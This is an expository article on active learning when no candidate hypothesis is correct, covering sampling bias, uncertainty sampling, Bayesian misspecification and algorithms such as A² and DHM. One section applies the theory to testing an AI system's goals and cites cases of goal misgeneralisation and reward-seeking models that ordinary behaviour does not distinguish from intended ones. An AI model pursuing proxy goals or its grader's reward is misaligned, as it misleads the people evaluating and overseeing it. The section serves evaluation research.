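# Importance weighting and random queries in active learning when no hypothesis is correct

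## Choosing which questions to ask, and the assumption that one candidate is right

Active learning is machine learning in which the learner chooses which inputs get labeled. In passive learning, which is more familiar, the labeled examples are a random sample. The choice matters because inputs are often easy to collect, but labels take much more work to get. Labeling ImageNet's roughly 15 million images took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years, according to Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023).

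A learner that chooses its questions well can learn from far fewer labels, but the inputs it asks about may be very different from the mix on which it will later be judged. This mismatch does little harm if one of the candidate rules is exactly right. If none is, the learner can settle permanently on a rule that is worse than the best candidate. Several methods fix this, most of them by adding random queries or reweighting the answers, but they require extra queries.

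### The learning problem

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* sets up the standard model. A fixed but unknown distribution P over pairs of an input X and a label Y is the target distribution, on which the result has to do well. The learner sees inputs freely, but each label stays hidden until the learner pays for it. A request for one label is called a query. For example, an input might be the description of a molecule, and its label whether the molecule binds to some target of interest.

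The learner also has a hypothesis class H, which is a set of candidate rules fixed in advance. Each candidate h assigns a label to every possible input, and its error is the probability that it mislabels a random draw from the target distribution:

err(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y]

The goal is to find the candidate with the smallest error on P. Since P is unknown, the learner cannot compute these errors, but it can return the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the labeled examples. This procedure is called empirical risk minimization. It is sound on a random sample from P because the share of mistakes each candidate makes on the sample approaches its error on P as the sample grows. This reasoning does not apply when the sample is not representative of P.

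The number of random labels the procedure uses depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible combination.

### Binary search for a threshold

In the standard example of how choosing questions can save labels, inputs lie on a line. Each candidate is a cutoff w, which labels x positive if x ≥ w and negative otherwise. Suppose one cutoff is always right. The error of any other cutoff is then the probability that a random input falls between the two. To reach error ε, a passive learner needs labeled inputs close to the true cutoff. A random input lands in an interval of probability ε only about once in 1/ε draws, so the learner needs about 1/ε labels.

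The active learner draws the same 1/ε inputs without labels and sorts them. The hidden labels are a run of minuses followed by a run of pluses, so the learner only has to find where they switch. It queries the median input first, then the 25th percentile if the label is plus or the 75th if it is minus, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining version space (the candidates that no label has ruled out), so the search ends after about log₂(1/ε) queries. Dasgupta points out that binary search takes about 20 labels where passive learning takes a million. Halving the error again would take the active learner one more label and the passive learner another million.

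Few classes are like this. The lecture slides *Active Learning* give an example in which the inputs lie on a circle and the candidates are straight lines in the plane. One candidate labels every input negative, and each of 1/ε others cuts off a separate sliver of the circle containing a fraction ε of the distribution. A negative answer from one sliver eliminates only one candidate, so the learner has to query the slivers one at a time. That takes about 1/ε queries, which is no better than passive learning.

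Hanneke and Yang (2015) found what separates the two cases, and *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) restates it. A class's star number is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some base candidate has this property: for every input in the set, another candidate differs from the base on that input and on no other in the set. If the star number is finite, the number of queries can grow like log(1/ε) for every target distribution. Otherwise, it grows at least like 1/ε in the worst case. Cutoffs on a line have star number 2, because moving a cutoff past the nearest input on either side changes only that input's label, but reaching a third input requires crossing one of those two. Lines in the plane have an infinite star number.

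These results are for the pool setting, in which the learner starts with a set of unlabeled inputs from the target distribution and may query any of them. In the stream setting, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner decides immediately whether to request each label. A less restrictive setting lets the learner make up its own inputs. For lines in the plane, this reduces the number of labels needed from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), because the learner can run something like a binary search using points that need not be in any pool.

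A large enough pool of unlabeled examples can sometimes replace membership queries. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, shows this for dividing planes through the origin when the inputs cover every direction and do not concentrate on any one plane. The number of labels needed stays small for all such distributions, but in three or more dimensions, no number of unlabeled examples fixed in advance is enough for all of them.

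A learner that can make up any input to ask about still needs some access to the target distribution. Without it, as Wang and Dughmi remark, all the probability might be on inputs the learner never asked about.

### When no candidate is right

The threshold example depended on some cutoff making no mistakes. A problem is realizable when such a candidate exists, and agnostic methods don't assume that one does. The two cases differ in the best-in-class error ν, which is the error of the best candidate in H on the target distribution and is zero when the problem is realizable.

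When ν is above zero, no learner restricted to H can get its error below ν, so the goal is to get close to ν. Zhu states this goal in its usual form, which is to return, with high probability, a candidate whose error is at most ν + ε. The term ε is the allowed excess error, or how much worse the returned candidate can be than the best in the class. (In the threshold example ν was zero, so excess error and error were the same.) Papers call the number of queries this takes the label complexity. A weaker requirement is consistency, which guarantees that with unlimited data the learner converges to the best candidate in its class.

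Without the assumption, passive learning is still consistent for any class of finite VC dimension d, but it needs more labels. Dasgupta puts the number at roughly d/ε in the realizable case and d/ε² in general. For d = 1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 labels in the realizable case and 10,000 in general.

In reporting results that Kääriäinen published in 2006, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, distinguish two reasons ν can be above zero. One is noise in the labels. Suppose there is a single input, whose label is positive with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε, and two candidates, "positive" and "negative". Picking the wrong candidate gives an excess error of 2ε. Finding out which candidate is better takes about 1/ε² labels, and choosing queries carefully cannot reduce that number because there is only one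 input to ask about.

The other case is misspecification, where the labels follow a fixed rule without any noise, but the rule is not in the class. Kääriäinen showed that about 1/ε² labels can still be necessary, even though asking twice always gives the same answer and even when the class has only two candidates. For example, the two candidates might disagree everywhere, while the true rule agrees with one of them on slightly more than half of the inputs, in no pattern the learner could exploit. Each query then settles one input and leaves the rest unknown, so the learner has to estimate a proportion from a sample.

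In that construction ν is close to one half. A smaller ν leaves room to save more labels. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that for every hypothesis class, the leading term of the lowest achievable number of queries is smaller than the corresponding term for passive learning by a factor proportional to ν. Choosing queries therefore still reduces the number of labels needed when no candidate is right, though usually not from a million to 20.

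Those statements describe what the best possible learner can do. A learner built for the realizable case, where some candidate is right everywhere, can do much worse than passive learning when that assumption fails. The slides *Active Learning* explain that in the realizable case, one wrong answer rules out a candidate for good, however unusual the question. Without that guarantee, a candidate that does badly on the queried inputs may still be the best in the class.

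Binary search can fail badly when no cutoff is perfect. Suppose the best cutoff is at the 90th percentile, with positive inputs above it and negative inputs below it, except for a small pocket of positives around the median that makes up one thousandth of the distribution. This cutoff has an error of 0.1%. Binary search queries the median first, gets a positive label and rules out every cutoff to the right. All its later queries fall to the left, where no label contradicts that decision, so it ends up with a cutoff near the median and an error of about 40%. Twenty random labels would have revealed the mistake, since about eight of them would have come from the region the learner misclassifies.

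The underlying problem is sampling bias, a mismatch between the inputs chosen for labeling and the distribution on which the learned hypothesis has to do well. More data does not necessarily fix it. Dasgupta gives an example in which a common type of learner, even with infinitely many labels, converges to a cutoff with twice the error of the best one in its class.

### Candidate goals as hypotheses

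The same setting applies to a tester who wants to know which goal a trained AI system pursues. An input is a test situation, and its label is what the system does there. A hypothesis is a candidate goal, which predicts an action in each situation. The target distribution is the range of situations the system will meet in use. A query is one observation of the system in one situation.

Choosing which situations to test is attractive here for the same reason as on the line, since most situations don't distinguish between the candidates. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for goals that produce the same behavior throughout training and different behavior outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. "Get the coin" and "go to that place"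 produce the same behavior on every such level, but a single level with the coin moved distinguishes them. When the coin was moved, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A current case is reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), ordinary behavior typically does not distinguish such a model from one that aims at what its developers intend, and experimenters have to shift the model's beliefs to see a difference.

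The translation is imprecise in one place, because a goal predicts an action only when combined with what the system believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of language models. It is also an open question which drives, if any, belong on the list.

The list of candidate goals may well omit the true one, as the obvious list does for at least one small system. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained to find cheese in mazes. In some test mazes it went to the cheese, and in others to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been during training. Always predicting the cheese was correct for 71.4% of the mazes, while a regression on three distances within the maze was correct for 82.4%. A tester who considered only "cheese"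 and "corner" would therefore have mistaken some of the network's regular behavior for noise.

Larger systems may be patchworks of this kind too. The post *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a bundle of narrow motivations, each active in its own contexts, can earn full reward if training uses only a few reward functions. It also suggests that patchworks may be less likely because such a bundle does poorly in unfamiliar training environments, and reinforcement learning then shifts influence toward motivations that apply more widely.

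In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) listed candidate goals for a hypothetical future system, from the written specification through reward and its proxies to a catch-all, "other goals". Three forecasters put the chance that "other" features prominently in the true account at 50%, 90% and 50%. For mixtures that switch between goals depending on context, they said 80%, 90% and 80%. These are guesses, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, but they come from people who had just tried to make the list complete. Adding "other" does not make the problem realizable. The entry predicts no particular action in any situation, so no observation can count for or against it.

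A tester can add candidates to the list, but a richer class generally needs more labels and may still lack a correct candidate. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied this problem in robots that infer what a person wants. In their example, the person pushes the robot's arm to keep cups close to the table, but the robot's class contains no objective that involves distance to the table. Keeping probabilities over the candidates does not help, because those methods assume that one candidate is right. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate both the objective and a confidence that drops when every candidate explains the person's input badly. They concede that in an expressive class some candidate will often explain the latest input tolerably well, in which case the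 misfit shows only after much more input.

A tester with a list of goals should therefore expect ν to be above zero, but may not be able to tell whether it is. What does an adaptive questioner need to find the best candidate when none is right, and how many extra queries does that take?

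## Dasgupta's four-group example: a learner that never finds its best candidate

Binary search went wrong around the pocket of positives because the learner queried one unrepresentative input and relied on its label. Dasgupta describes a learner that instead fails because it never queries the inputs that would correct it. It queries a few inputs chosen at random, fits a candidate to their labels, then repeatedly queries the unlabeled input closest to the current candidate's boundary and refits. This common method is usually called uncertainty sampling, because the candidate's predictions are least certain near its boundary.

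### Four groups and two cutoffs

The inputs again lie on a line, this time in four groups, and the candidates are again cutoffs. Two cutoffs matter. The best one, w*, lies between the large minus group and the small plus group. The other, w, lies in the middle of the mixed group, where the labels switch from minus to plus.

| Group, from the left | Share of inputs | True labels | Error from w* | Error from w |
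|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large minus group | 45% | all minus | 0 | 0 |
| Small plus group | 5% | all plus | 0 | 5% |
| Mixed group | 5% | left half minus, right half plus | 2.5% | 0 |
| Large plus group | 45% | all plus | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.5% | 5% |

No cutoff classifies every point correctly, because the small plus group lies to the left of the minuses in the mixed group. The best-in-class error ν is therefore 2.5%.

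As the cutoff moves from left to right, the error falls to 2.5% at w*, rises to 7.5% once the cutoff has passed the small plus group, falls to 5% at w, and then only rises. A learner that starts near w and makes only small improvements will not cross the 7.5% peak to reach w*.

### How the learner gets stuck

Suppose the learner begins with ten random labels and all of them come from the two large groups, which happens about 35% of the time. All the minuses are then far to the left and all the pluses far to the right, so the learner puts its cutoff near the middle of the line, inside the mixed group. It then queries the unlabeled input nearest to the cutoff, which is also in the mixed group.

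If the answer is minus and some cutoff classifies every point correctly, everything further left must also be minus, including the whole small plus group. The learner assumes such a cutoff exists, so it searches further right, and its queries close in on the point where the mixed group's labels switch. It converges to w without ever querying the small plus group, and w correctly classifies every point the learner has queried.

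More labels only help the learner locate the switch inside the mixed group more precisely. It chooses each query based on its current cutoff, which depends on earlier labels, and none of those labels leads it to query the small plus group.

In Dasgupta's account, every query after the first sample lands in the mixed group. This depends somewhat on how the learner fits its cutoff. If a learner always puts its cutoff halfway between the nearest minus and the nearest plus, a first answer of plus will move the cutoff far to the left. The next query may land in the small plus group and reveal the mistake.

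Whether the learner finds w* depends heavily on the size of the first sample. The chance that n random inputs all miss the small plus group is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for 10 inputs and 8% for 50. If the sample includes an input from that group and no minus from the mixed group, the learner starts with a cutoff to the left of the small plus group. The labels it then queries near that cutoff are consistent with it, and the learner converges to w*.

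If the sample includes both, no cutoff fits all the labels, and the learner picks the one with the fewest mistakes. Suppose the sample has one label from the small plus group and two minuses from the mixed group. Then w makes one mistake and w* makes two, so the learner starts in the mixed group. Its queries there turn up more minuses, and each is another mistake for w* but not for w. The learner can thus settle on the wrong cutoff even after seeing the small plus group, because it counts mistakes on a sample that heavily overrepresents the mixed group. A larger first sample makes this unlikely, since on average it contains twice as many inputs from the small plus group as minuses from the mixed group.

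The same query rule would do no harm if some cutoff were right everywhere, because the inputs it skips would have the labels it assumes. A learner that considers every plausible cutoff, instead of only the current best, would still query the small plus group. One that draws a tenth of its queries at random would pick an input from that group about once in 200 queries.

### Why the starting point matters

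Mussmann and Liang, in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, explain failures like this one by the shape of the error curve. A small shift in the boundary changes the labels only of inputs right next to it, which are the inputs uncertainty sampling queries. Each answer is therefore a noisy measurement of the slope of the error at the current boundary. They proved that for standard models such as logistic regression, with a smooth distribution, a large enough pool and enough regularization, the learner moves downhill on average until the curve is nearly flat. It may stop at a local minimum, like w, and which minimum it reaches depends on where it starts.

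They illustrated this with four clusters of points in the plane, holding 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data. The best straight boundaries each misclassify one whole cluster. Starting from one random label per class, uncertainty sampling ended with an error of just over 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the two starting points. Random sampling led to an error of 18%.

Some of the uncertainty-sampling runs therefore beat random sampling. This can happen because logistic regression minimizes a smooth stand-in for the error, and when the model is wrong, the boundary that minimizes the stand-in can differ from the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Mussmann and Liang also cite Lewis and Gale's original 1994 paper on uncertainty sampling, in which a classifier trained on 999 chosen examples scored higher than one trained on all 319,463 for 6 of 10 text categories.

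On real data, the bias hurt more often than it helped. Mussmann and Liang ran uncertainty sampling on 25 public datasets, with first samples of 2 to 7,000 labels and ten runs for each size. On most datasets, for most sizes of first sample, it ended with a higher average error than training on all the data. Both the average error and the spread between runs fell as the first sample grew. They conclude that the common practice of starting with one example per class is poor.

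### Missed clusters in practice

Text classification is the usual example of this failure outside simulations. Dasgupta and Langford, in *A tutorial on active learning*, cite work by Schütze as a practical case. Mussmann and Liang credit Schütze and colleagues with describing a "missed cluster effect", in which the learner never queries any documents from some clusters. For example, a collection of news stories on one topic might contain a small group with unusual vocabulary. If the first sample misses that group and the classifier confidently rejects its stories, uncertainty sampling gives them low priority for labeling.

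The learner's own labels may give no sign that this has happened. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, studied systems that may deploy a classifier only if it performs well enough. They found that the bias of actively chosen training sets makes it hard to tell whether the classifier has learned a category, and gave evidence that no general and efficient method solves this problem. They also identified some situations in which active learning can still succeed. The four-group example shows why it is hard to tell whether a classifier has learned a category, since at w the learner classifies all its labelled points correctly but has a true error of 5%.

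Loog and Yang (2016) studied the problem more generally in *An empirical investigation into the inconsistency of sequential active learning*. They tested popular methods that ignore sampling bias and concluded that these methods can work very well but "provide inconsistent solutions", meaning that they need not converge to what random sampling would find.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide this failure because their pools are finite. In a pool of 1,000 inputs, the mixed group has only about 50, so the learner soon runs out of them and has to query the other groups. Once it has labeled the whole pool, it has the same data as a passive learner.

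Li's (2020) Delft master's thesis, *Sampling settings in active learning for investigating inconsistency*, shows the effect on artificial data. Li placed three clusters on a line, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides. The learner queried inputs from the middle cluster and one of its neighbors, and turned to the third cluster only after it had used up the first two. Li suspects that with an endless supply of inputs it might never query the third cluster, though the experiments don't establish this. Because no single cutoff can classify all three clusters correctly, missing one sometimes lowered the learner's error.

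Li also measured how unrepresentative the chosen inputs were, using a simpler problem with one cluster per class. Randomly chosen inputs averaged 1.01 units from the best boundary, while those chosen by uncertainty sampling averaged 0.23 units. When Li let the learner query the same input repeatedly, it eventually alternated between two inputs, one on each side of its boundary.

### The Bayesian reply

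A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for each candidate and updates it after every answer. Bayesians have an argument that such a learner can ignore how it chose its questions. It rests on the likelihood principle, which says that data should affect our view of a hypothesis only through the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data actually observed. Let xₜ be the t-th input queried, yₜ its label, and q the probability that the learner picks xₜ given the earlier inputs and answers. The probability of the whole record under a candidate h is then a product over all the queries:

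P(record | h) = ∏ q(xₜ | earlier record) · P(yₜ | xₜ, h)

The learner doesn't know which candidate is true when it picks an input, so q is the same for every h and cancels when the learner compares two candidates. Given the same inputs and answers, the learner should reach the same conclusion whether it chose the inputs actively or at random, so there is no bias to correct.

This is valid if one of the candidates is true. Suppose instead that none is, and a Bayesian learner faces the four groups. It assumes that one cutoff is right, but that each label has a 5% chance of being flipped, wherever the input lies. Each minus it finds in the mixed group has probability 0.95 under w and 0.05 under w*, so the odds shift toward w by a factor of 19. Ten such answers alone give odds of about six trillion to one in favor of w, the worse cutoff.

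If the same learner labels 1,000 random inputs, w makes about 50 mistakes and w* about 25. The odds are then about 10³² to one in favor of w*. The learner applied Bayes' rule correctly and started from the same assumptions both times. The conclusions conflict because it wrongly assumed that mistakes are spread evenly, when they are concentrated in particular groups. When no candidate is true, the probabilities concentrate on the candidate that best fits the inputs the learner asked about, which may not be the best on the target distribution.

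*Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (MacKay, 1992) proposes three Bayesian measures of how informative a query would be, and notes that they all assume the hypothesis space is correct, "which may prove to be their main weakness". *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that experiments designed around a wrong model can be ineffective or even counterproductive, and proposes a worst-case approach to both choosing the experiments and learning from them.

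Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured the damage in simulations. The true relationship between input and outcome was a quadratic curve plus noise, and the target distribution was uniform between 0 and 100. A Bayesian learner fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, choosing each of 100 queries to be as informative as possible about the model's parameters. Across 1,000 simulated experiments, the researchers compared it with a learner that chose its queries at random. With the quadratic and the cubic, which can both represent the true curve, the adaptive learner's predictions improved faster than the random learner's and ended up equally good. With the straight line, the adaptive learner predicted worse than the random one.

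In the straight-line case, the learner's measure of information is a quadratic in x that curves upward, so its maximum is always at one end of the range. The learner therefore queries only the two ends, and fits a line that joins the ends of the curve and misses the middle. For the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, ignoring noise, that line has a mean squared error of 1/30, while the best line has 1/180. Sloman and colleagues point out that in this kind of model the choice of the next query does not depend on earlier answers, so the learner would make the same queries even if the truth were a straight line.

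The harm disappeared when the learner assumed ten times as much noise (a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 100). Even with the original queries, this learner showed almost no harm, so the improvement came from making vaguer predictions rather than from choosing better queries. But a learner that assumes more noise can conclude less from the same amount of data.

They also tested a problem closer to identifying goals, in which the learner infers someone's preferences from choices between 200 gambles and a sure outcome of zero. All the candidates came from expected utility theory, which says that people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed that theory, the learner found the right candidate faster with adaptive questions than with random ones. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, adaptive questions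 led to systematically worse predictions than random questions did.

Sloman and colleagues recommend testing whether the model fits and assuming more noise if it may not fit. They also suggest adding exploratory trials, so that the learner doesn't ask only the questions that are most informative under its model.

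## Asking wherever plausible candidates disagree, and the least this can cost

Uncertainty sampling missed the small plus group because it queried only the inputs next to its current best cutoff. A more cautious learner keeps every candidate that could still be the best and queries any input on which two of them disagree. This method needs no weights and no reserved random queries, but the learner must be slow to discard candidates.

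### From CAL to A²

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner introduced the idea in 1994 for realizable problems, and Dasgupta calls their method CAL. Inputs arrive in a stream, and the learner keeps track of its version space. If any two remaining candidates disagree about a new input, the learner queries its label and drops the candidates that predicted it wrongly. If they all agree, it infers the label. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two remaining candidates disagree.

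The learner can check whether a new input is in the disagreement region without listing the candidates. It adds the input to its data first as a plus and then as a minus, and each time runs an ordinary learning program that looks for a candidate fitting all the data. If the program finds one both times, the input is in the region.

Dasgupta calls this strategy "mellow" because the learner queries any input that is at all informative instead of searching for the most informative one. It can still save a lot of labels. In many realizable problems, the probability of the disagreement region halves after every fixed number of labels, so the number of queries grows like log(1/ε), as in binary search.

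When no candidate is always right, CAL can discard the best one, because a single contrary label eliminates a candidate permanently. On Dasgupta's four groups, the result depends on which inputs arrive first. If a plus from the small group comes before any minus from the mixed group, CAL drops every cutoff to the right of that plus and converges to the best cutoff, w\*. If the minus comes first, CAL drops w\*. All the remaining cutoffs then label the small plus group negative, so CAL never queries it and converges to the worse cutoff, w. Such pluses are twice as common as such minuses, so CAL converges to w one time in three.

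*Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) fixed this with an algorithm called A², for "agnostic active". The learner queries a random batch of inputs from the disagreement region and uses the labels to compute a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's error there. It drops a candidate only if its lower bound is higher than some other candidate's upper bound. For example, it drops a candidate with an error between 25% and 35% if another's is between 10% and 20%, but keeps it if the other's is between 20% and 30%. Once the disagreement region has shrunk by half, the learner starts a new round with a batch from the smaller region.

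The bounds are valid because each batch is a random sample from the region. Outside the region, the remaining candidates all agree, so they make the same mistakes there, and the one with the lowest error inside the region also has the lowest error overall. The learner stops when the probability of the region times the remaining uncertainty about the lowest error inside it is at most ε. If the region holds 4% of the inputs, an uncertainty of 25 percentage points is enough for an excess error of 1%.

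For some classes, A² can find a nearly best candidate with fewer labels than it would take to estimate that candidate's error equally precisely, a result Balcan and colleagues call "almost contradictory". This is possible because the learner doesn't query inputs on which the candidates agree, so it doesn't find out how often they are all wrong there. A tester using this method could identify the best goal on a list without learning whether it describes the system well.

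### Filling in the undisputed labels

In 2007, Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni proposed a simpler algorithm, DHM. *Activized Learning* (2011) credits it with setting "a new standard for computational and aesthetic simplicity" among agnostic methods. In DHM every input gets a label, which the learner either queries or fills in. Let errₜ(h) be the share of the first t inputs on which candidate h disagrees with these labels, and let hₜ be the candidate with the lowest share. In Dasgupta's slightly simplified version, the learner keeps the candidates

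Hₜ₊₁ = {h in Hₜ : errₜ(h) ≤ errₜ(hₜ) + Δₜ}

The slack Δₜ comes from a standard bound on how far an error measured on t inputs can be from the true error, and it shrinks as t grows. The learner queries the next input if the kept candidates disagree about its label, and otherwise fills in the label they share.

Some filled-in labels will be wrong, since no candidate is right everywhere, but these errors don't affect the comparison between kept candidates. Suppose the learner has seen 1,000 inputs, queried 300 and filled in the other 700, 20 of them wrongly. One candidate makes 25 mistakes on the queried inputs and another makes 35. Both are also wrong on the 20 wrongly filled-in inputs, so their true totals are 45 and 55, while the learner counts 25 and 35. Because it undercounts both by 20, the difference between them and their ranking are still correct.

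This reasoning applies only to candidates the learner has kept. A dropped candidate may be right about some of those 20 inputs and still be scored as wrong, because it disagrees with the filled-in labels. The slack therefore has to be large enough that the learner never drops the best candidate. A slack taken from a valid bound ensures this with high probability.

On the four groups, DHM does not miss the small plus group. Even if the first ten labels all come from the two large groups, DHM keeps every cutoff between them, including w and w\*. These cutoffs disagree about the small plus group, so DHM queries each input from that group.

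The learner also sees the disputed inputs in their true proportions, so it finds evidence against w twice as often as evidence against w\*. The error rates of w and w\* differ by 2.5 percentage points, and after about 1,070 inputs this difference is three standard deviations. A passive learner would label all 1,070, while one that queried only the two small groups would label about 107. DHM would need somewhat more than 107, because cutoffs just inside the large groups also stay plausible for a while.

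### How much of the input space stays disputed

The number of queries depends on how fast the disagreement region shrinks as the kept candidates get closer to the best one, h\*. Dasgupta defines the distance between two candidates as the probability that they label a random input differently. Let B(h\*, r) be the set of candidates within distance r of h\*, and DIS(B(h\*, r)) the inputs on which at least two of them disagree. The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, is the largest ratio between the probability of this region and r:

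θ = sup P[DIS(B(h\*, r))] / r, over all r > 0

Each candidate in the set differs from h\* on at most a fraction r of the inputs. But they can differ from it on different inputs, so the region where candidates disagree can cover much more than a fraction r.

When the candidates are cutoffs on a line, a cutoff is within distance r of the best one if at most a fraction r of the inputs lie between the two. These cutoffs lie on both sides of the best one, so the disagreement region has probability 2r and θ = 2.

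Intervals are much harder. Suppose each candidate labels the inputs inside some interval positive and all others negative, and the best interval contains 1% of the inputs. A tiny interval anywhere else on the line differs from the best one on just over 1% of the inputs, because it misses the whole best interval and wrongly includes only a few other inputs. For r just above 1%, B(h\*, r) therefore contains tiny intervals everywhere, and the disagreement region is the whole line. The ratio is then about 1/0.01, so θ is at least 100. In general, θ is at least one divided by the probability of the best interval.

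The learner needs this many queries only to find the interval. Once r is below 1%, every candidate in the set overlaps the target, and the candidates can disagree only near its two ends. The region where they disagree then has probability at most 4r, and learning proceeds as if θ were 4. But finding a first positive input takes about 100 random queries, and no choice of queries avoids this if the learner has no hint where the interval lies.

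Some analyses therefore use only the limit of the ratio as r goes to zero, which is 4 for intervals. They count the labels used in the initial search separately, and that number does not depend on ε. Sharma takes the largest ratio over values of r above ε, since the learner doesn't need to distinguish candidates more finely than that. This maximum is at most 1/ε, because no region has a probability above one.

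The coefficient is small in several other cases. It grows no faster than the square root of the dimension for dividing planes through the origin when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on the coefficient for decision trees, which classify an input by a sequence of simple tests.

### Query costs when no candidate is right

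According to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), the disagreement coefficient characterizes the worst-case rate at which A² converges. It appears in the costs of CAL and DHM too. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, Dasgupta gives these numbers of labels for a class of VC dimension d:

| | Active learning | Passive learning |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable problem | θd log(1/ε), with CAL | d/ε |
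| Best-in-class error ν | θ(d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²), with DHM | d/ε + dν/ε² |

The term with ν² is roughly the number of random inputs the learner has to see times the probability that an input falls in the disagreement region. When ε is small compared with ν, any learner, active or not, has to see about dν/ε² inputs to get within ε of the best candidate, but an active learner asks for labels only in the disagreement region. After a while, every kept candidate has an error close to ν. Such a candidate can differ from h\* only where one of the two is wrong, which is at most about 2ν of the inputs. The disagreement region therefore has a probability of at most about 2θν, and multiplying this by dν/ε² gives θdν²/ε², apart from the factor of 2.

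In a realizable problem, the disagreement region keeps shrinking toward zero. When ν is above zero, the region may stop shrinking at a size proportional to ν, and the learner must then keep querying a fixed fraction of the inputs.

The next table compares the main terms for d = 10 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and θ.

| Best-in-class error ν | Passive labels, dν/ε² | Active queries, dν²/ε² | Ratio |
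|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 50 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 20 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 25% | 25,000 | 6,250 | 4 |

The other terms add about 1,000 labels to the passive column and 200 to the active one. As the class gets worse, both kinds of learning need more labels and the advantage of choosing queries shrinks. Choosing from a list of goals that describes a system badly therefore takes many labels, even for a tester who only wants the best goal on the list.

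The number of queries also depends on the required precision, ε. If ε is about as large as ν, the term dν²/ε² is only about d, and the logarithmic term dominates. Once ε is well below ν, halving ε quadruples the number of queries.

DHM's guarantee multiplies the active column by θ. With θ = 2, the 250 queries at ν = 5% become 500. With θ = 100, they become 25,000, five times the passive number. The bound then no longer guarantees a saving, but it doesn't imply that DHM would do worse than passive learning, since DHM never queries more inputs than it sees.

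### The lower bound

Other ways of choosing queries can't avoid the term dν²/ε² in general. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that for any hypothesis class there are distributions on which every active learner needs at least about ν²/ε² queries. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) raised this lower bound to dν²/ε² for every class with a finite VC dimension above one, when ν is between 2ε and one quarter.

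The construction starts with d inputs that the candidates can label in every possible combination. One "heavy" input carries most of the probability, and its label is always positive. The other d − 1 inputs share a probability of β = 2(ν + 2ε). Each of these has a majority label, chosen at random in advance, but a query returns that label with probability only ½ + γ, where γ = ε/(ν + 2ε).

The best candidate predicts all the majority labels, and its error is β(½ − γ) = ν. A candidate that gets a quarter of them wrong has an error of ν + ε. To succeed, the learner must therefore work out more than three quarters of the majority labels, and it can't infer any of them from the answers for other inputs.

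With ν = 5% and ε = 1%, the heavy input has a probability of 86%, and each of the others returns its majority label 64% of the time. Finding the majority label of one of these other inputs takes about 1/γ² queries, or 49, ignoring constants. The learner has to do this for most of the d − 1 inputs, so it needs about (d − 1)/γ² queries, which is at least on the order of dν²/ε².

A passive learner faces the same coins, but 86% of its labels are for the heavy input. An active learner can skip that input, which reduces the number of labels it needs by a factor proportional to ν. The remaining inputs are equally hard for both learners.

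The proof uses labels that vary from one query to the next, but fixed labels mixed without any pattern can be just as hard to learn, as in the earlier example of misspecification. So a tester whose system always acts the same way in the same situation could still face this problem. However, the bound describes the worst distribution for each class, and an easier distribution may need fewer queries.

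### Removing the disagreement coefficient

The main terms of DHM's upper bound and this lower bound differ by a factor of θ. For nearly two decades, it was unclear whether choosing queries helps for classes with a large θ when no candidate is right. Hanneke's 2025 theorem shows that it does, even for a class like intervals, because the leading term of its bound contains neither θ nor any similar factor.

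Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, describe the strategy behind this result as "adaptively isolating variance regions", and use a similar one for passive learning. Their passive algorithm first drops the candidates that do clearly worse than the best. Among the rest, it looks for pairs that have nearly the same error but disagree on many inputs. It moves the inputs where such a pair disagrees into a separate region, and repeats this until it finds no more such pairs. In what remains of the original region, any candidate that is nearly as good as the best also gives nearly the same labels. The algorithm then applies the same procedure to the separated inputs, and finally returns a candidate that does well in every region.

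A rough calculation shows why separating these inputs can remove θ from the number of labels active learning needs. Two candidates with errors near ν can disagree on at most about 2ν of the inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. Suppose the separated inputs have total probability m, of order ν. To compare candidates there to precision ε overall, the learner needs precision ε/m within the region, which takes about d(m/ε)² labels. With m close to ν, this is dν²/ε². DHM spreads its queries over the whole disagreement region, which can be θ times as large. In the rest of the input space, candidates with similar errors are nearly identical, and the number of labels needed there grows only as 1/ε.

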